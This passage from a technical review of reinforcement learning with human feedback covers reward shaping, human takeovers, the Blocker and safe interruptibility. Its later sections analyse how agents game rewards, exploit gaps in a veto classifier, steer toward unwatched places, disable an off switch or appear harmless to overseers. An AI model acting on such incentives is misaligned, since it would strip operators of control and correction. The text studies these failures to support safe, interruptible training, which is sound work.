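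### Potential-based shaping

The standard remedy comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and adds this reward when the agent moves from s to s′:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The theorem is that this addition leaves the set of best policies unchanged. The proof takes one line of algebra. Along any route s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted sum of the added rewards over T steps is

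$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t}\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice, with a plus sign when the agent enters the state and a minus sign when it leaves, so the two cancel. As T grows, the γ^T term goes to zero, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent starts. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy by the same amount and doesn't change which policy is best.

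Let Φ be 1 at the kerb and 0 everywhere else. Arriving at the kerb now adds 0.95 × 1 − 0 = 0.95, and leaving it adds 0.95 × 0 − 1 = −1. The departure comes one step later, so its discounted value is −0.95, and the round trip adds 0.95 − 0.95 = 0. The table compares the robot's options once it is at the kerb, with p = 0.9.

| Option | Task reward only | Bonus of 1 per arrival | Potential of 1 at the kerb |
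|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Take the detour | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Step back and return for ever | 0 | 9.7 | −1 |

The potential lowers the value of every action by 1, which does not change their order. Klassen notes that under any policy, the value of state s and the values of all actions in it fall by Φ(s), so each action's advantage stays the same.

The robot does learn differently along the way. Wiewiora showed in 2003 that, for a learner that keeps a table of action values, shaping with Φ has the same effect as starting the table at Φ(s) instead of 0, provided the learner chooses actions by comparing values within a state. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, sets out this result and warns against extending it to neural networks without qualification. Where this result holds, the designer uses the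 potential to give the robot an initial estimate of how promising each place is, and experience then overwrites that estimate.

A good choice of Φ(s) is close to the value of each state under the best policy. If the two were equal, every state would have a value of 0 after shaping, and the robot would need to look only one step ahead. Nobody knows those values before training, but a rough estimate may be enough. In a grid where each step gives a reward of −1 and moves succeed about 80 per cent of the time, Ng and colleagues estimated a state's value as minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

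### What the theorem requires

The rewards cancel only if F uses the same γ as the agent, a detail that is easy to get wrong. If the designer leaves γ out and gives a reward of 1 for arriving and −1 for leaving, each round trip from the pavement has a discounted return of 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, so the agent again gains slightly from repeating the loop.

The potentials must also be bounded, and the potential at the end of an episode must not depend on what the agent did. Designers usually set this final potential to 0. Suppose the robot is on a street with no detour and p is 0.81, so crossing is worth 0.5 and stopping is worth 0. Correct shaping changes these values to −0.5 and −1, and the robot still crosses. If the designer forgets to reset the potential when the robot ends its errand by stopping at the kerb, stopping is worth 0.95 − 1 = −0.05, more than crossing, so the robot stays where it is.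 When rewards are not discounted, Klassen also requires every policy to eventually reach an end state from which no more reward can come.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Bahrpeyma takes this to mean that no other form of shaping is safe in every environment. Readers often take it to mean that every other form is harmful, but the kerb bonus would do no harm on a street where the robot had to pass the kerb exactly once. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the result by describing all the changes to a reward that preserve the best policies in a given task. But a designer who relies on such an exception has to know the environment well enough to rule out loops, because an agent in training is very good at finding any that the designer missed.

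The theorem also concerns the best policy, which a real learner may not reach. A misleading potential can send the robot to the wrong places for weeks. If the company stops training during that time, the robot will keep making mistakes that more training would have corrected.

### Why praise creates loops

Human praise rarely takes the form of a potential function. For the shaping rewards to cancel, a trainer who rewards the robot for reaching the kerb would have to penalise it by almost exactly the same amount whenever it leaves, whatever the reason. A trainer who says "good" when the robot approaches carefully is unlikely to scold it for backing away to let a pushchair pass.

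Ho and three colleagues tested how people teach, first in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) and then in a larger set of experiments, *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019). Participants recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk taught a virtual dog to walk along a path to a house without entering a garden. The yard had nine tiles, and the correct route took four steps. After each step, participants gave feedback with a slider that ran from −1 (a mild shock) through scolding, nothing and praise to +1 (a few treats).

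In the first experiment, 39 people judged 24 isolated moves, each by a different dog. Together, the moves covered every possible step. The researchers then added up what a single dog would earn for a loop up the path, along it, and back to the start through the garden. This loop earned an average of +1.20, although it included two tiles the dog was supposed to avoid. Of the 39 people, 36 gave feedback that rewarded at least one loop. The researchers judged this partly from people's own answers about which treats and punishments a dog would accept.

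Sixteen people rewarded any step on the path, even one leading away from the house, while 15 rewarded only correct steps. Under the first approach, a dog could collect praise by walking back and forth on the path without going near the garden. Changing the labels on the scale made little difference. When the scale had only physical rewards and punishments, 36 of 40 people rewarded a loop, and when it had only praise and scolding, 35 of 40 did.

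People withdrew some of their praise once a dog had learned. In the second set of experiments, participants trained one dog whose improvement the researchers had scripted. When the dog walked the circle after two days of perfect performance, it earned an average of +0.67, and 24 of 37 people still gave it a positive total. In a separate experiment with 41 people, the dog walked the circle after seven perfect days and earned an average of +0.19, which was not significantly different from zero. People continued to give some praise for correct steps, so other loops may still have earned a positive total.

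The last three studies, each with 180 participants, used dogs or a virtual child that really learned. Four of the six learning algorithms maximised the feedback as reward. The other two treated it as evidence of what the teacher wanted, and kept a probability for each policy π* the teacher might have in mind:

$$P(\pi^* \mid \text{history}) \propto P(\pi^*) \prod_i P(f_i \mid s_i, a_i, \pi^*)$$

Here f_i is the feedback on action a_i in state s_i. Praise for a step raises the probability of every policy that includes it, but repeated praise gives the learner no reason to return to that step to collect more. One of these learners began with 2,592 possible policies, all equally likely.

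People taught all six kinds of learner to keep to the path, but they reliably taught the full task only to those that treated feedback as evidence. The reward-maximising learners tended to loop along the path, collecting praise without entering the house. They were capable of learning the task, since a simulated teacher that gave a large reward for entering the house and punished backward steps taught it to all six. The human teachers did not adapt in this way. They gave the looping learners no less praise for intermediate steps, and in one study they gave slightly more to the learners that planned ahead, which were among the best at exploiting it. In general, people were worse at training the algorithms that were better at maximising reward.

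A nine-tile yard is much simpler than a city street, and these learners had no reward except the teacher's. A task reward could outweigh some careless praise, but it would have to be strong, because an agent can earn praise repeatedly by going in a loop and can make a delivery only once. People also seem to expect feedback to be read as a message when they are the ones receiving it. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expected a harmless punishment with a clear message to work as well as a harmful one.

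TAMER and COACH address the problem in different ways, but neither adds up praise. Other approaches keep the extra reward and try to make it safe.

### Potentials that change over time

Trainers change their minds, and a fixed potential gives them no way to do so. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that the guarantee survives if the potential changes during training, as long as the added reward uses the right version at each end of a step:

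$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) - \Phi_t(s_t)$$

The sum still cancels, because the version that counts when the agent enters a state is also the one that counts when it leaves.

To see why the timing matters, suppose a trainer is enthusiastic while the robot approaches the kerb and sets the kerb's potential at 3, then lowers it to 1 as the robot arrives. With the correct pairing, the robot receives 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 on arrival and loses 0.95 after discounting when it leaves, for a total of 0. If the software uses the old potential for both ends of the approach, the robot receives 0.95 × 3 = 2.85 on arrival and still loses 0.95 when it leaves. It gains 1.90 on each trip, which gives it an incentive to keep the trainer enthusiastic.

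Bahrpeyma points out that modern training systems can easily make this mistake, because many of them store past steps and learn from them again later. If the software recalculates the potential of the state the agent entered but keeps the originally recorded potential of the state it left, the terms no longer cancel. Recalculating both with the current potential function is sound at that moment, but the shaped problem then changes slightly after every update. The theorem does not cover how well the agent will learn under those conditions.

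Whether Devlin and Kudenko's theorem applies also depends on what makes the potential change. The theorem covers potentials that change on a schedule fixed in advance. Some work, including *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025), instead derives the potential from the agent's own value estimates as they improve. Bahrpeyma cautions that, for such potentials, the theorem does not by itself protect the best policy of the original task. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* suggests this protection matters because earlier attempts at shaping had changed the best policy in unpredictable ways.

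A person can therefore revise a potential throughout training without changing the goal. They still have to express their advice as a potential, and people don't give praise in that form.

### Turning praise into a potential

*Dynamic potential-based advice*, a method from 2015, was meant to do this conversion automatically. Let H(s, a) be the trainer's reward for an action. The agent learns a second set of action values, Φ(s, a), from the trainer's reward with its sign reversed, and receives

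$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s', a') - \Phi(s, a)$$

where a′ is the next action. Once the agent has learned Φ for its current policy, it satisfies

$$\Phi(s, a) = -H(s, a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(s', a')\big]$$

and rearranging this shows that the average of F is exactly H(s, a). The agent receives the trainer's praise as given, in what looks like the safe form.

Later work showed that the method is not safe. If F equals the kerb bonus, the robot has the same reason to loop as before. The argument fails because the telescoping sum now leaves −Φ(s₀, a₀), which depends on the agent's first action, so the returns of policies that start with different actions no longer all shift by the same amount.

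Shaping with a fixed Φ(s, a) lowers each action value by Φ(s, a), so the agent can correct the flaw by adding Φ(s, a) back when choosing an action. But this restores the original task values, which removes the advice too. Bahrpeyma concludes more generally that advice about actions must change how the agent selects actions and must stay out of the reward. Knox and Stone's action biasing uses advice in this way.

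### Fading the bonus or correcting it

A simpler fix is to gradually reduce the weight β on the added reward towards zero, as Knox and Stone did. The kerb loop is then worth 9.7β, which is less than the value of crossing once β is below about 0.51.

A looping robot never finishes an errand, so a schedule that lowers β after each errand would leave β at its starting value. The designer therefore has to count steps or impose a time limit. Once β reaches zero, the task reward alone defines the goal again, whether the trainer's advice was a mistaken bonus or a sensible warning missing from the task reward.

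Iterative correction is meant for cases where the original reward is wrong. In ITERS (iterative reward shaping), a person watches what the agent has learned to do and marks stretches of behaviour as unwanted. They can also explain what was wrong, which allows the system to apply the judgement to similar stretches. The system turns this feedback into an added reward for the next round of training, and the person then reviews the agent's behaviour again. The added reward is intended to change which policy is best.

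How well this works depends on what the person happens to see. Suppose someone catches the robot looping at the kerb and adds a penalty of 0.5 for each step back. A round trip now earns −0.5 + 0.95 × 1 = 0.45, and repeating it forever is worth 0.45/0.0975, or about 4.6. On a day when p is 0.9, crossing is worth 5, so the robot crosses and the problem seems to have gone. In poorer light, with p at 0.85, crossing is worth 2.5 and the detour 4, both less than the loop, so the robot goes back to looping. A penalty of 1 would have made the loop's value negative whatever the light. The person can discover in the next round that 0.5 is too small if they watch the robot in poor light.

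### Rewards written by language models

Writing a reward by hand is slow, and since 2024 several research groups have used language models to do it. The model reads a description of the task and writes the reward as a short program. An agent trains on that reward, and the model revises the program based on the results. The person who describes the task may never write a numerical reward, such as the −40 for an unsafe crossing.

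Bahrpeyma's August 2026 review classifies this as *reward replacement*, although it resembles shaping. The generated program usually replaces the task reward, so there is no original goal for the theorem to preserve. A person who describes the task in words influences the goal, but the language model sets the details, which can determine whether a robot crosses at p = 0.85. Ibrahim and colleagues list the dangers of hand-made rewards, including loopholes that let an agent score highly without doing the task, and generated programs can have all the same problems. For example, "Reward the robot for making progress towards the customer" could easily become a bonus for each arrival at the kerb.

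Newer work gives the model a safer role. Müller and Kudenko (2026), whom Bahrpeyma cites, use vision-language models, which process images as well as text, to compare an agent's attempts and update a shaping potential. If the potential satisfies the theorem's conditions, a poor comparison can waste training time but cannot change which policy is best. This approach is sensible where the task reward is sound. Where a generated program must replace the task reward, designers can at least search for loops before training by adding up the reward the program would give for repeating a route that ends where it began.

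### Who ends up setting the goal

Potential-based shaping does not change which policies are optimal, so a trainer cannot use it to override the task reward, whether by carelessness or for a good reason. Suppose the task reward counts only parcels, and the trainer wants the robot to stay out of crowds, so they give crowded pavements a potential of −5. With a discount factor of 0.95, the robot receives a shaping reward of −4.75 for entering a crowd and +5 for leaving it one step later. The second reward is worth 4.75 after discounting, so the two cancel. The robot may avoid crowds early in training, but once fully trained it will take the shortest route even if that leads through a crowd.

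| Kind of shaping | Effect on the best policy | What the person controls |
|---|---|---|
| Potential, fixed or correctly updated | None | What the agent tries while learning |
| Advice on action choice, fading to zero | None once it has faded | Many of the agent's early actions |
| Bonus or praise added at a constant weight | May change it | Part of the goal, often by accident |
| Iterative correction | Changes it on purpose | The goal, in the situations the person reviews |
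| Language-model program replacing the task reward | Defines it | The goal, as far as someone checks the program |

The choice between them depends on how far the company trusts its task reward. If the reward is right but learning is slow, a potential lets people speed it up without the risk that their habits of praise will become part of the robot's goal. If the reward omits something that matters, a person has to be able to change it, and someone must then watch for reward loops. Similarly, no potential will make a fully trained robot consult its operator more often than is already worthwhile given c, the penalty for asking.

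## Learning from human takeovers

An operator who grabs the controls as a delivery robot rolls into an occupied road gives it more information than a trainer who presses "bad". The takeover shows that the operator objected, when they objected and what they did instead. It may also prevent an accident, whereas a penalty works only after the robot has made the mistake. But the operator may react late, steer badly or take over because the robot did something harmless but unfamiliar to them. Learning methods differ in which of these errors they can tolerate.

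The Cycle-of-Learning framework, proposed in 2018, places takeovers between human demonstrations of the whole task and evaluative feedback. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) describes takeovers as a way to avoid behaviour that could lead to a catastrophe.

### A classifier that imitates the person's vetoes

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) wanted to train an agent without a single catastrophe, meaning an action the overseer considers unacceptable even at the start of training. A person watches every step. If the agent proposes a catastrophic action, the person replaces it with a safe one, and the agent receives a penalty instead of the usual reward. The system records whether the person blocked each action and trains a neural network, the Blocker, to predict these decisions. Once the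 Blocker predicts them well enough, the person leaves and the Blocker vetoes actions for the rest of training.

The Blocker scores each action and blocks any that score above a threshold. Saunders and colleagues set the threshold low enough to catch every catastrophe in the training data, which meant also blocking some safe actions. The person does not have to be good at the task, but must watch constantly and recognise every catastrophe in time to prevent it.

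Two of the researchers oversaw agents playing three slowed-down Atari games. A person watched for the first 4.5 hours, then the Blocker took over for 12 to 24 hours. No catastrophes occurred in Pong and Space Invaders, where the forbidden actions were simple. In Road Runner, where the agent was not allowed to lose a life on the first level, the death rate was 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight.

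In Road Runner, the agent could score more by dying at the right moment and replaying part of the level. An earlier Blocker failed after 16 million frames, when the agent found a corner of the screen where the Blocker did not detect the danger. The researchers had designed the experiment and labelled the 20,000 frames themselves over a few hours, but they had still made enough mistakes to affect the Blocker. They spent 20 minutes correcting the labels, and after retraining, the average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001.

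Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's time as

$$C = t \times \rho \times N$$

where t is the time needed to judge one step, N is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs, and ρ is the number of steps watched for each such example. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 120 and 166, which gives about 4.4 hours. After the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, ρ rose to about 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from that agent would take about 110 days. As an agent improves, each remaining mistake therefore costs the watcher far more time to find.

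### Raising the value of the person's action

Human-AI Copilot Optimization, or HACO, also learns what to do instead of the action the person rejected. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, tested it in a driving simulator. The person sits at a steering wheel, presses a paddle to take over, and decides when to return control. HACO has no task reward. It learns an action value Q by minimising the average of

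$$\big[y - Q(s, \hat{a})\big]^2 + I\,\big[Q(s, a_n) - Q(s, a_h)\big]$$

Here a_n is the agent's action, a_h is the person's, and â is whichever of the two the car carried out. The indicator I is 1 during a takeover and 0 otherwise. The second term raises the value of the person's action and lowers the value of the agent action it replaced. The first term spreads these values to earlier steps, because y is the discounted value of the next state, adjusted to encourage the agent to try varied actions.

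The agent also tries to avoid takeovers. The first step of each takeover has a cost that depends on the angle between the two commands:

$$C = 1 - \cos(a_n, a_h)$$

The cost is 0 if both commands point the same way and 2 if they are opposite. When Li and colleagues removed it, the agent drove straight for the edge of the road, because this forced the person to take over, which led to highly valued actions. When they charged a flat cost of 1 instead, the agent learned not to move at all. Neither version completed any test drives. Li and colleagues blame late takeovers, because a flat cost can punish an agent that is already correcting its mistake, whereas the graded cost is small if the person is making the same correction.

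With the graded cost, training took about 50 minutes. The person drove for 8,316 of 30,000 steps, or 28 per cent, and the share fell as training went on. The agent then completed 83 per cent of drives on unfamiliar roads without help. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm with a task reward reached 82 per cent, but needed a million steps and had about 2,770 safety violations during training, compared with HACO's 30. HG-DAgger, which trains the agent to copy what the person does during takeovers, reached 4 per cent. When the person took over less often but for longer, HACO's success rate fell to 40 per cent in a single run. HACO's agents also drove slowly and gave way too often, probably because people tend to rescue a car by slowing it down.

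Proxy value propagation, or PVP, replaces HACO's open-ended comparison with fixed targets. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, train Q on takeover steps to minimise

$$\big[Q(s, a_h) - 1\big]^2 + \big[Q(s, a_n) + 1\big]^2$$

and spread these values to other steps as HACO does, again without a task reward. Suppose the delivery robot is rolling into the road and the operator steers it back to the kerb. Turning back now has a target of +1 and continuing a target of −1. The step that took the robot into the road can inherit a value of up to 0.95, because a good action is now available from there. PVP thus teaches the robot how to get out of trouble, but does not directly discourage it from getting into it.

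In the simulator that Li and colleagues used, PVP reached 86 per cent success with the person driving for 37 per cent of 40,000 steps. In the video game Grand Theft Auto V, training took 16 minutes and the person drove for 1,200 of 20,000 steps. Peng and colleagues removed random exploration from the agent's actions because participants found it exhausting to watch and correct a car that kept twitching. They assume that the person stays attentive and always demonstrates the right action.

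### Treating the takeover as the penalty

Reinforcement learning from intervention feedback, or RLIF, drops the first of these assumptions. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, argue that it is often easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. A safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision is right to intervene, but an agent that copies the driver learns only to brake hard. It would do better to avoid the situation. RLIF therefore uses the takeover itself as the reward:

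$$r_t = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the person takes over at step } t+1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then carries the penalty back to earlier actions. If the delivery robot leaves the kerb and is penalised ten steps later, leaving has a value of −0.95¹⁰, or about −0.60, while waiting has a value of 0. The robot learns to wait even though nobody intervened when it set off. The person still decides when to take over and for how long, and their actions enter the training data, but those actions do not need to be good.

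Luo and colleagues model when a person takes over from an agent. The person compares the agent's action with their own. If their own seems better by more than a margin δ, they take over with probability β, typically 0.95. Otherwise, they take over with probability 1 − β, or 0.05.

In simulation, a one-legged hopping robot reached 108 per cent of the reference score after training with an expert that reached only about 15 per cent. HG-DAgger reached 25 per cent with an equally weak expert. When a weak expert trained a walking robot, the robot scored 103 with well-timed takeovers and 19 with randomly timed ones. Luo and colleagues then had a person train a real robot arm. After 20 minutes, it could fit a peg into a hole with a 1.5-millimetre tolerance 100 per cent of the time. It also learned to unfold a cloth, with 95 per cent success.

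### Takeovers with a separate reward

HIL-SERL, a system for training robot arms, uses human takeovers to correct the robot and a separate classifier to define its goal. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) first train the classifier to recognise when a task is complete, and reward the robot only then. The operator gives 20 to 30 demonstrations, then watches the robot practise and takes over with a hand-held controller to correct it. Each training update draws half its data from a store that initially holds the demonstrations and half from a store of the robot's own experience.

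After 1 to 2.5 hours of training, the robots achieved near-perfect success on almost all tasks, which included assembling parts of a computer and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. On average, they succeeded about twice as often as robots trained by imitation learning with the same amount of human data. Takeovers carry no penalty, so a nervous operator may slow training but does not directly teach the robot that a harmless action is bad.

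HIL-SERL has become a standard point of comparison. *ReF-HIL* (2026) tests its own method against HIL-SERL, HG-DAgger and a third system on five real tasks, including precise assembly and handling soft objects. The method aims to get more from each correction by shaping the agent's value estimates around the person's actions. The tests measure human intervention as well as success and speed. Other researchers use takeovers to fine-tune vision-language-action models, large networks that turn images and instructions into robot movements. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) cites two such methods, ConRFT and HAPO, but criticizes them for using reinforcement learning for the entire task instead of dividing it into stages.

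Most of these systems still need an operator to watch continuously. *UniIntervene++* (2026) instead has a second agent decide when to take over, which corrections to make and when to return control. This agent learns alongside the robot's policy. A person can still take over if both agents fail.

### Letting an agent call the person

Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy, or AGSA, also uses a second agent to decide when to transfer control, but a person still supplies the corrections. Xue, An and Yan, in *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, call it the gating agent. At each step, it estimates the long-term value of calling the person and of leaving the learning agent in control, and chooses the higher. The person then controls the system for a fixed number of steps and gives two judgements. One is whether the call was justified, and the other is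 whether this stretch of human control went better than the previous one. The gating agent learns from the reward

$$r_g = I + \lambda \sum r_\psi$$

where I is the judgement of the call, r_ψ is a reward model trained on the comparisons, and λ sets its weight.

The learning agent receives a reward of −1 for the action before each call and 0 otherwise, much as in RLIF. It does not train on the person's actions, so the person can be a clumsy driver and need not watch between calls. However, AGSA assumes that the person's judgements are accurate.

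Xue and colleagues tested AGSA with students who had little or no experience of the driving simulator. They also added random delays and changes of speed to imitate remote operation. The table compares their results with the earlier driving experiments. All the figures come from the same family of simulated roads, and the last column gives the success rate without a person.

| Method and test | Training steps | The person's part | Success |
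|---|---|---|---|
| HACO, original test | 30,000 | Watched throughout, drove 28% | 83% |
| PVP, original test | 40,000 | Watched throughout, drove 37% | 86% |
| HACO, repeated for comparison with PVP | 40,000 | Watched throughout, drove 48% | 14% |
| PVP, repeated for comparison with AGSA | 20,000 | Watched or drove throughout | 17% |
| RLIF, repeated for comparison with AGSA | 20,000 | Watched or drove throughout | 19% |
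| AGSA | 20,000 | Watched or drove 40% | 40% |

Each method did much better in its developers' own test than in later comparisons. PVP's success rate fell from 86 to 17 per cent, possibly because of the delays, the less experienced drivers or the shorter training. HACO's fall is harder to explain because three researchers worked on both papers, though the original test used a steering wheel and the repeat used a keyboard. Such large differences suggest that success rates depend on the person, the controls and the training time as much as on the algorithm.

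AGSA's advantage is clearer in the test by Xue and colleagues, where all three methods faced the same difficulties. Its success rate was more than double that of either PVP or RLIF. Participants rated the concentration it required at 1.6 out of 5, compared with 4.5 for PVP and 4.7 for RLIF. AGSA also had fewer safety violations during training, but its trained agent had 5.8 per test drive, compared with 3.9 for RLIF's.

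### When silence does not mean approval

The methods that rely on a watcher to time takeovers also learn from the steps at which nobody intervened. Peng and colleagues state the assumption openly: a lack of intervention indicates that the agent's behaviour matches human preferences. They also derive a bound that shows what happens when the watcher misses things. The expected discounted number of unwanted actions during training is at most

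$$\frac{\kappa + \epsilon\psi}{1-\gamma}$$

where κ is the chance per step that the agent does something unwanted and nobody stops it, ε is the corresponding error rate of the person's own actions, and ψ is the intervention rate. For the two delivery robots that shared an intervention rate of 1 per cent, κ is 0.09 and 0. If the operators' own actions are perfect, γ is 0.95 and each attempt counts as one step, the bound is 0.09/0.05 = 1.8 for the first robot and 0 for the second. The guarantee depends on κ, which the takeover records do not reveal.

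Missed mistakes do more damage if the operator also stops harmless actions. Suppose the delivery robot can reach a customer by darting between moving cars or by taking an unfamiliar path through a courtyard. The operator often looks away, so they stop only 30 per cent of the dashes into traffic. The courtyard is safe, but it makes them nervous, and they take over on 40 per cent of those trips. If each trip involves one choice, RLIF's average reward is −0.3 for the dash and −0.4 for the courtyard, so a robot that only avoids takeovers will learn to prefer the traffic.

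More training would only make this ranking more certain, and a larger penalty would multiply both values without changing their order. (If the robot could also refuse the errand, it would, like the HACO agent that learned not to move.) RLIF's model of the person rules this case out because it requires takeovers to be more likely after bad actions than after good ones. Luo, Dong and colleagues tested a case close to this one, with random takeovers that were equally likely after good and bad actions. Even these did serious damage when the expert was weak.

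A Blocker has the same problem. If it learned this operator's habits accurately, it would score the dash at 0.3 and the courtyard at 0.4. A threshold of 0.35 would block only the courtyard, and one of 0.25 would block both, which is safe but closes a useful route. No threshold would block only the dash. HACO and PVP offer some protection, because every takeover also shows the robot what the operator would do and raises the value of that action. But if the robot had to choose between the two original routes, the one with more takeovers would still tend to look worse.

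One response is to keep a separate task reward, as HIL-SERL does. Suppose one dash in 100 ends in a collision that reduces the reward by 40, so the dash is worth 0.4 less than the courtyard on average. If each takeover is penalised by w, the robot gains only 0.1w by choosing the dash, so it prefers the courtyard as long as w is below 4. This works only if the reward accounts for the danger, which a classifier that checked only whether the parcel had arrived would not do. Adding a reward also doesn't always help. When Peng and colleagues gave PVP the simulator's reward, its success rate was 76 per cent, compared with 86 per cent without it. For people who demonstrate bad actions, they suggest a separate penalty for serious harms, with training constrained to keep that penalty low.

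Another response is to let people judge takeovers afterwards, when they have time to think. Xue and colleagues show why this can help. In one of their examples, a model trained to imitate people's takeovers requested help while the car was driving safely near a hazard, probably because people had been overcautious in similar places. A model that requested help when its uncertainty was high failed to do so in a dangerous place, since such a place can become familiar after a few visits.

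AGSA's judgements could correct the needless takeovers in the courtyard, because the operator could say that those calls were unjustified. They are less likely to reveal the missed dashes, because the operator judges only the calls that the gating agent makes, and a missed dash triggers no call. The reward model could still give the dash a low score, but in simulated locomotion tasks, with trained policies in place of people, Xue and colleagues concluded that the reward model did not generalise well to the learning agent's own actions.

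The company could find the missed dashes by reviewing recordings of moves that nobody stopped. If the robot tried each route 1,000 times, the operator would let 700 dashes and 600 courtyard trips go ahead. More than half of the moves the robot had learned to treat as approved would then be dangerous, so even a small random sample would reveal the problem.

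## How the agent's objective represents the person

RLIF can train a robot to prefer traffic to a quiet courtyard because its objective counts a takeover only as a penalty. A designer can represent the operator as a feature of the street, a cost, a limit on what the robot may do, or someone who knows what the robot is meant to achieve. Each choice changes a different part of the learning problem and gives the robot a different incentive to accept or avoid control.

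| The person is | What changes in the mathematics | What the agent has reason to do |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the environment | The probability of each next state includes the person's overrides | Go where overrides are rare |
| A cost | Involving the person subtracts c from the reward | Consult the person less as c rises |
| A constraint | Some actions are unavailable in some states | Take the best allowed action, or go where fewer rules apply |
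| The holder of the goal | The reward depends on a quantity θ that only the person knows | Learn about θ from what the person does |

### The operator as part of the street

Suppose the robot is at a junction and can drive to either of two roads, both safe to cross. Crossing the first earns 10, but a cautious operator watches that road and stops half of all attempts, and a stopped attempt earns 0. Nobody watches the second road, and crossing it earns 6.

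An ordinary Markov decision process describes the world by P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. If the designer includes the operator in this function, crossing the watched road becomes an action that succeeds half the time. Its average reward is then 5, so the robot takes the unwatched road, which gives 6. The robot would also gain by disabling the operator's stop button if doing so reduced its reward by less than 4, because the watched road would then give 10.

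The robot has a reason to escape oversight even though this objective includes no term for it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes the same bias in a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 1 for carrying a box in from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. It rains half the time, and a person must then shut the robot down and carry it inside. These interruptions lower the average reward for going out to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay in and sort boxes, although the company still wants it to work outside.

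### What a stopped attempt teaches

To keep the operator separate from the street, Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, add one function to the usual model:

$$\mathcal{P}_A(a \mid \pi, s)$$

This is the probability that the system carries out action a in state s when the agent's policy is π. Without overrides, it equals π(a | s). On the watched road, the policy may be to cross every time, but the probability is 0.5 for crossing and 0.5 for stopping. Langlois and Everitt call the result a *modified-action Markov decision process*.

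In the model, the value a learner gives to crossing depends on which action it credits with the reward. A learner that credits the executed action records a stopped attempt as "stop, 0" and a completed one as "cross, 10", so it values crossing at 10. A learner that credits its own proposal records both under "cross", so it values crossing at the average, 5, and goes elsewhere.

Common algorithms also differ in how they value the step after the present one. Q-learning updates its estimate for the executed action towards

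$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

where the maximum assumes that the agent will get to take its best action next. Another standard algorithm, Sarsa, uses the value of one particular next action instead of the maximum. With overrides, that could mean the action the policy chose ("virtual Sarsa") or the one the system carried out ("empirical Sarsa"). The table gives the resulting values at the junction, one step before the crossing, with γ at 0.95.

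| Learner | Value of heading for the watched road | Value of heading for the unwatched road | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 | 0.95 × 6 = 5.7 | Watched |
| Virtual Sarsa | 9.5 | 5.7 | Watched |
| Empirical Sarsa | 0.95 × 5 = 4.75 | 5.7 | Unwatched |
| Direct search for the policy with the highest total reward | 4.75 | 5.7 | Unwatched |

Langlois and Everitt prove the general result behind the first two rows, that a policy satisfying Q-learning's equations is optimal for a world without overrides. This is because the override function does not appear in those equations. Virtual Sarsa also ignores overrides, even though it learns about the policy it is following. This contradicts earlier researchers' explanation that the difference between Sarsa and Q-learning depends on whether an algorithm learns about the policy it is following, as Sarsa does, or the best policy,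 as Q-learning does.

An agent that responds to overrides can avoid them in two ways. It can steer towards situations with less oversight, for example by hiding or by disabling an off switch. It can also adjust its present behaviour so that the overseer has no reason to step in, and a policy might even look harmless to someone inspecting its internal workings. Direct search for the highest reward creates an incentive for both. Empirical Sarsa creates only the first incentive, because it accounts for overrides in later steps but not in the current one. Its equations also have no solution in some environments. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa create neither incentive. *Discovering Agents* (2022), a later causal treatment, makes the timing explicit by allowing the agent's policy to depend on how overrides work, but not on whether a particular override has happened.

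### Safe interruptibility and its price

Orseau and Armstrong had already given a name to the property that Q-learning has. An agent is *safely interruptible* if interruptions may bias its learning for a while but the bias vanishes, so that it ends up acting as though nobody would interrupt it again. They write an interruption as a temporary change of policy:

$$\pi_{\text{int}}(a \mid s) = \eta I(s)\,\pi_{\text{stop}}(a \mid s) + \big(1-\eta I(s)\big)\,\pi(a \mid s)$$

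Here π_stop is the behaviour the operator imposes, I(s) sets how readily an interruption begins in state s, and η caps the probability of interruption below 1. Without the cap, the operator could stop the robot every time, and it would never learn that the watched road gives a reward of 10. η can rise towards 1 during training, but it must rise slowly enough that the robot keeps trying every action in every state.

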